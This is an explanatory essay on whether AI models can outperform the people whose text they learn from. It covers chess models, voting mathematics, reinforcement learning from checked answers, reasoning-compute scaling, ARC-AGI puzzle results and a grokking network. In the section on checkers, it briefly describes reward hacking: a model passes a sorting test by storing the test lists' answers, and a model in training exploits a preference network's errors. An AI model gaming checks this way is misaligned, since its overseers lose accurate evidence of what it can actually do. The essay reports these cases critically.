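They began with a proof that seems to support the ceiling. Suppose several experts are equally likely to answer any given question, and each possible answer has a score. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If it draws its answers at random according to these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The "average" argument is correct here, although it applies to the experts' scores rather than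 their answers.

The model can exceed this limit if it favours its most probable answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. Each probability is raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 raises the top move to 66%, and 0.1 raises it above 99%. Near zero, the model always plays the most probable move, which amounts to holding a vote among the players it learned from.

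Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with about 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks received the games as text in standard chess notation, without board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

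| Highest rating in the training games | Rating at a temperature of 0.001 | Better than every player in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | no clear gain over 1500 | No |

By the Elo formula, a 450-point lead gives the first model an expected score of about 93% against the best players in its training data. It surpassed them only at low temperatures, as the proof requires.

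The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each of the first model's moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensible moves but lose because of an occasional blunder, so avoiding blunders at critical moments can raise a player's rating by hundreds of points. Even at the lowest temperature, the model still played below master level and chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time.

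After about 15 moves almost every game is unique, so the network can't take this vote by counting past moves and has to treat similar positions alike. When the researchers mapped its internal representations, positions tended to group by who was winning.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games weren't diverse enough. They looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Low diversity is a plausible explanation, but all three models ended up near 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. Three rating caps aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

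The basic effect also appears outside this experiment. Anderson and colleagues had already noticed that each version of Maia plays above the level of its training games, and they compared the version trained on 1100-rated players to "a committee". Lichess listed that version at 1582 in slow games, but the size of the gain is uncertain because ratings for fast and slow games aren't interchangeable.

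Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia articles, and lower temperatures improved the scores. This confirms that reducing random variation helps with language, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text. A proper equivalent of the chess test would need a large body of writing by people of known, limited ability, but writers don't have ratings as chess players do.

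### What a majority vote can and can't fix

Weak players can produce a stronger one for the same reason that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority has a 64.8% chance of being right. Adding more voters raises this further, as long as each is right more than half the time.

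| Independent voters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that a larger crowd is more reliably wrong about popular misconceptions. When there are many possible answers, though, the correct one doesn't need a majority. If 20% of people know the answer and the other 80% make different mistakes, the correct answer still gets the most votes. A model can even outperform the only person it learned from. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise plays at random, the best move is still their most common choice. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature model trained on this player's games would be stronger than the player.

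All of this depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose everyone gives the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions, and each person has an independent two-thirds chance of being right on the rest. Each person is then right 60% of the time, as in the table. An enormous crowd would reach 90% and improve no further.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts, or that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. Their chess models avoided mistakes that some of the players would also have avoided.

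### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could outperform the people who wrote its training text. They invented a world of people, places and the relationships between them, so that the models couldn't know any of the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained small language models on the paragraphs.

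When the experts' mistakes were independent, voting improved accuracy, as expected. A model that learned from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

A model can also learn whom to follow on each subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that gives their answers in the same proportions scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, more than either expert. It doesn't need a low temperature to do this because, unlike in Zhang's proof, the experts aren't equally likely to answer every question. If both wrote equally often about each field,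 the model would score 70%, the same as the experts.

Abreu and colleagues confirmed this with simulated specialists. With enough specialists, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each one knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and it did better the more closely the specialists kept to their own subjects. This is probably how a chatbot can be competent in law, medicine and cryptography at once, which no single person is. Specialization also partly gets around shared misconceptions, because a minority of experts can outweigh a mistaken public if they write most of the text on their subject. Both effects still require someone to know each answer.

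The way of outperforming people that is most relevant to abstraction is to combine facts that no single person knows. Suppose one expert knows who taught a certain musician, and another knows where that teacher was born. Neither can say where the musician's teacher was born, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combining facts that a single expert knew. On questions that needed facts from two experts, the model scored 34%, while a simple strategy of guessing based on which answers were common would have scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it scored more than 60%.

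So a model can reach a conclusion that none of its sources could have reached, but the conclusion is modest. It joins two known facts in a pattern the model had practised many times, and anyone who saw both facts could do the same. The model knew nearly all the separate facts, so it scored poorly without written steps because it had difficulty combining them. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", the development of an ability that isn't in the data at all.

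Recent experiments with groups of language models fit the mathematics of voting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, because answers can differ widely and still err in the same direction. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), models from three families discussed their answers to four kinds of problem, including reviewing scientific papers and forecasting sports results. Discussion reduced the groups' errors more than pooling independent answers did, and the models kept the benefit when they answered alone afterwards. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. If a model has learned a mistake shared by everyone who wrote its training text, more copies of it will only agree on the mistake. Correcting it takes a test other than agreement, such as an experiment or a proof.

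## Can learning from checked answers and longer reasoning take models past human text?

After pretraining, developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks whose answers can be checked without relying on what most people believe. For example, a proof checker can verify that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, just as the rules of chess determine who has won. In board games, this approach produced programs far better than any human player. In language models, it has clearly made correct answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about how much of the gain is new ability. Accuracy has also tended to rise only with the logarithm of the compute used.

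### Learning from a score

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form of the training, which is a loop. A training program picks a question and has the model write several answers. Another program, the checker, scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and picks another question.

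GRPO, a popular version of this method, compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, so the average score is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average and become more probable, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less probable. If all 16 answers fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a serious limitation on hard problems, because if the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer.

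Human ability doesn't limit training on checked answers, because the score doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the answer. A valid proof scores 1 even if no mathematician would have thought of it, and a popular misconception scores 0. Training is limited instead by what the checker can judge correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where a program can check answers. It also warns that a wrong answer can pass the check. For example, if a checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, a model can pass by writing a program that just stores the sorted versions of those lists.

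When no program can judge the answer, developers often have a second network, trained on people's preferences, score it. *What Broke & Why* warns that such a network only approximates what people want, so a model in training can find and exploit the network's errors.

Checkers also differ in how much people must already know. For many mathematics questions, the checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, so someone must have solved the question first. The model can find a better route to the answer, but it can practise only on solved problems. A proof checker or the rules of a game need no answer key.

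### Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games and started with random moves. It won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

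AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search program uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network is then trained to suggest the move that the search chose and to predict who eventually won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The network could keep improving by copying the search because the search always played a little better than the network alone. Researchers have since extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught some of them to grandmasters.

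David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that AI in general should now learn this way. They accept that imitation has given language models very broad competence, but they expect it to reach a limit because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs aren't in any existing text. They predict that new agents will "acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience" (quoted in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*). They also object to training models on people's scores of untried plans, because a model trained that way can't discover ideas that its judges underrate. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) connects their argument to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a program can check.

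The argument is convincing where answers can be scored quickly and reliably. A computer can play millions of games of Go in days, but a trial of a new drug takes years, and more computing power can't make the patients respond sooner.

Language also differs from Go in how learning can start. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two random players produce something to learn from. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10^100 chance of writing a particular 20-token answer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models. Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned from human text.

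### Trying again and again

A model can also solve more problems by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
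| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | about 6,900 |

The pattern in this table may also explain some logarithmic returns. If a test has equally many problems at each of these four levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in tries brings roughly one more level within reach. The score then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tries, even though the model hasn't changed.

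The formula requires the chance of success on the particular problem, and an average over many problems can mislead. A model that succeeds on 1% of its tries overall might solve one problem in 100 every time and never solve the rest, in which case repeated tries would not help.

More tries also help only if a person or program can identify a correct answer. If each try has a 1% chance of being correct, 69 tries give an even chance of at least one correct answer, but nearly all the answers will be wrong. A proof checker can find the correct one immediately. Without a checker, a person has to examine them all, and a majority vote is little help because an answer that appears 1% of the time is rarely the most common.

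OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much it matters to recognize the right answer among many attempts. The post introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 scored 74% with one try per question. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

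OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 programs per problem. The system generated many candidates and selected 50, which earned 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The system did no selection in that case, and the correct programs were identified by the contest's own tests.

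### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward it, so the training may only make the model more likely to do what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counting a problem as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when given one try each, but as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

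Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the untrained model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, at least one answer came from correct reasoning.

A small example shows how training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem on 20% of tries and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 tries at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

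*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from researchers at NVIDIA, replied that longer training does expand what a model can solve, if developers keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*, allowing up to 16,384 tries per question on some tasks. Their team included four of the ProRL researchers, so the test was unlikely to be biased against ProRL. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388.

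A model can solve or miss questions near the edge of its ability by luck. If it solves a question once in k tries on average, it will fail all k tries about 37% of the time. But luck alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so the gap between 48 and 175 looks real.

Those totals also leave out large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model and its starting model both reached 100% with 2,048 tries, but in one try the ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly and its starting model only 12%. That is a large improvement for most users, who want a correct answer the first time.

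Later evidence is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) mostly found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort answers by method. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the untrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

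Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a method was new to the model, because a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16. Binary search is also in every programming textbook, so the model had presumably read about it. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it chooses methods it already has.

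Researchers can study this more closely in chess, where they can check each move. Shen and colleagues pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. On easy puzzles, training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could lead the model to play correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

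It is also unsettled whether training can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen chains of two problems learned through reinforcement learning to handle longer ones, but models that had only practised the separate problems made no progress on chains. The researchers acknowledge that this failure conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they had learned separately.

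Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. An answer should count as new if the model could not have found it in a realistic number of tries before the training. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in that sense training can never add an answer that wasn't already there. The same was true of AlphaZero, whose random starting network gave every legal move some probability, but few people would say that its later play was already present in that network in any useful sense.

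By that standard, greater reliability can become a new ability on long tasks, where small errors add up. Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99.9% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from about 1 in 38,000 to 9 in 10. An experiment on short problems would show only that an existing skill had become more reliable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise says that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

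None of these experiments used a frontier model. Yue's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Wu's main tests used models with 1.5 billion. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often narrows the range of answers, but weak evidence of a limit on what the largest training runs can achieve. Models' later mathematical discoveries are a more direct test of that limit.

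### Two straight lines

OpenAI's post on o1 included two charts that people have since used to estimate the returns to reasoning. One plotted accuracy on the AIME, with one try per question, against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used while answering. On both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The compute axes had no numbers, but Toby Ord estimated that each covered a factor of about 100. By his reading, which Epoch AI summarises, using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute.

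In odds, the inference gain is from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and the training gain is from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4 for inference and 2 for training. Training looks much worse either way, but in odds both relationships are power laws.

Straight lines like these don't show that a model reasons well. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that simply repeating attempts gives a similar line on a test whose problems vary in difficulty. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says OpenAI's charts provide little evidence of this.

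### How much comes from thinking longer?

In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He first estimated how much better the reasoning model was at the same answer length, then how much it gained from reasoning for longer.

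| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME exams | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The split matters because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. On the competition mathematics, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long. Ord also warns that scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little compute because it started as a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. After two more tenfold increases, it uses ten times as much compute as pretraining, and the total is 11 times the compute of pretraining alone.

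The percentages depend on how one divides the credit between training and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning helped because training had taught the model to use it, and the earlier model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. Ord's point about costs doesn't depend on how the credit is divided.

Epoch AI accepts much of his analysis but thinks the evidence on training is limited because it rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes. The choice of algorithm can also change how fast models improve with compute. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

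Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones often look better on tests than they are in practice.

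Models may also give longer answers because they are doing bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that if a ten-hour task needs ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, the cost per hour of human work saved hasn't risen. The worrying case is a model whose compute cost keeps rising relative to what a person would charge for the same task. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably not of this kind, but it illustrates its argument with invented data, so this still needs to be tested.

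Developers can also turn long reasoning into training data. A model reasons at length about many problems, a checker removes the wrong answers, and a new model learns from the rest. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in a similar way. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) treats the distinction between inference compute used in training and inference compute used to serve customers as crucial, because the two have very different effects. If reasoning improves the next model, the developer can spread the cost of that reasoning over everyone who uses the model.

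Some evidence suggests that models can learn new methods this way. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than the model it started from, no matter how many tries each had. But that experiment needed a stronger teacher. A model can improve by learning from itself only if long reasoning and a checker produce better answers than it usually gives, as search did for AlphaZero.

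Ord expected progress from scaling compute to slow substantially. Overall progress hasn't slowed, and the time horizons METR measures grew faster in 2026 than before. But those gains also reflect better algorithms and larger budgets, so they don't show that the returns to reinforcement learning were better than he thought.

### When the line bends

Accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, since it can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-curve described training results more reliably than a power law did. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives its formula as

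r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here r is the share of answers that are correct, r₀ is its starting value, C is training compute, and A is the value r approaches as compute grows without limit. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The formula rearranges to (r − r₀)/(A − r) = (C/M)^B, so the ratio of the gain so far to the gain remaining grows as a power of compute.

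Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, and B is 1.

| Compute as a multiple of M | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 79% |

In the first three rows, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The next tenfold increase in compute adds about 5 points, whereas extending the line would bring the score to 100%.

Real training runs are often too short to show the bend. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two runs, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. So a straight line can fit one stage of training well but predict the next poorly.

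Each curve's ceiling is specific to a model, training method and set of problems. In the large study behind the S-curve formula, which used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, a larger model surpassed a smaller one while using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues found that chess models improved faster under reinforcement learning when they had first trained on more human games. The same pattern held for a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Human text therefore still affects how quickly a model learns from a checker's rewards, even though it may not limit what the checker can reward.

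## Do models form abstractions that people lack?

Rewarding a model for correct answers can favour a concept that nobody has written down, but this doesn't show that any model has formed one. The clearest examples of such concepts are the ones that chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Language models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles at least as efficiently as most people. This is abstraction, but people can find these rules too.

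### Puzzles without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this kind, the first grid contains several shapes, and the second contains all of them except the top and bottom ones. Someone who sees the rule can apply it regardless of the shapes' size, colour or number.

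The best entry in a 2024 competition solved 54% of a hidden set of these puzzles. OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% on another hidden set, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier one. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, had harder puzzles, but people could solve all of them without training. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to discover what each control does and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, but no leading model scored above 1%. The scoring rule exaggerated the gap. A model's score on a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where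 a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%, even though it finished the level.

Still, the models did badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a control did without working out the point of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves.

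The test was nearly solved six months after its launch, according to the scores in *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
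| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores in the last column reflect both better models and changes in the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. The setup that preserves reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

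In that setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The model tracked each game in its own compact notation, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the planned moves.

The 99.9% run was still expensive, at about $19,000. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, so the hidden set had at most 110, and each game cost at least $170. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they attempted and finished. But more reasoning did not always cost more. In the notes-only setup, the model scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort, perhaps because better plans needed fewer moves.

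It is less clear how far this skill carries over to other problems. Developers could study the format once ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a private test that suggests some of them trained for it. On the private test's puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with models it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

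### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied whether models solve such puzzles using the rule the designer intended. The group uses ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell 2023) found a large gap in accuracy between people and GPT-4. Two years later, the gap had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues 2025) reports that o3 solved 77% of 480 puzzles and people solved 73%.

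But the researchers also asked the models to state their rules. For the puzzle with the top and bottom shapes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. The models received each grid as a table of digits, one digit per colour, and Gemini treated the numerical order of the digits as meaningful.

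A rule of this kind sometimes gives the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least common colour numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to be correct. When o3 had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the people's rules, and leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%.

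Stated rules are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer matched the rule. A bigger problem is that people saw coloured pictures. Someone who saw only digits might also start looking for patterns in the numbers, but the researchers didn't test this.

The group tested whether models depend on the digits by replacing each one with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. A solver that relied only on shapes and positions should have scored the same, so part of the original score probably reflected familiarity with the usual format.

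Newer models have made the group's accuracy findings out of date, but its findings on shortcuts may still hold. The 27% figure is for o3, and Beger and colleagues didn't examine any of the models that now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 does penalize some shortcuts, because a model using a rule that fits only the first level of a game will waste moves on later ones.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested models' consistency by giving them ten test grids per puzzle. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles and tested only downloadable models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If every grid had the same independent 63.5% chance of success, a model would solve all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The models had therefore fully worked out some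 rules but had only a partial or unreliable grasp of many others.

The team also looked at the models' internal representations of the puzzles, which clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, and much less by the designers' concepts. Puzzles about moving objects were often grouped together even when their rules were quite different. So the models formed general categories, but not quite the ones the designers used.

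An unintended rule is a failure if the goal is to think like a person. It is more ambiguous as evidence of whether models can go beyond human concepts, because a rule that people wouldn't have thought of might be a fragile coincidence, like Gemini's, or a good method.

### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of such a method in a very small network. The network received no text and no explanation of its task, which was addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

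There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. It soon memorised those answers but failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The team then worked out from the network's parameters what it was computing:

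1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It adds the angles of a and b without ever adding the numbers. For this it uses identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
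3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
4. It does all this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results for each c, and picks the c with the highest total.

The last step matters because a single frequency may barely separate neighbouring answers. If k were 1, the right answer, 37, would score 1 and its neighbours, 36 and 38, would score 0.998. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. All five waves peak at 37 and largely cancel elsewhere.

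The researchers confirmed this by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found that the jump in accuracy was less sudden than it looked, because the network began building the general method after about 1,400 passes, long before it did well on unseen pairs. A penalty on large parameters then gradually removed the memorised answers, which needed larger parameters than the general method. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never did more than memorise.

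The network learned a rule that nobody had taught it and that most people would not use. A correspondent quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* calls the network's mixture of sines and cosines one that "no human would think to write down". But the correspondent also argues that many approximate solutions lie close together and that training moves gradually from worse ones to better ones, so the network didn't have to find a single isolated solution.

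Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. The method also depends on the network's design. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can solve the problem without these identities.

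Experts already knew this mathematics, which is why the researchers could recognise it. A concept no expert had would be much harder to spot among a network's parameters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

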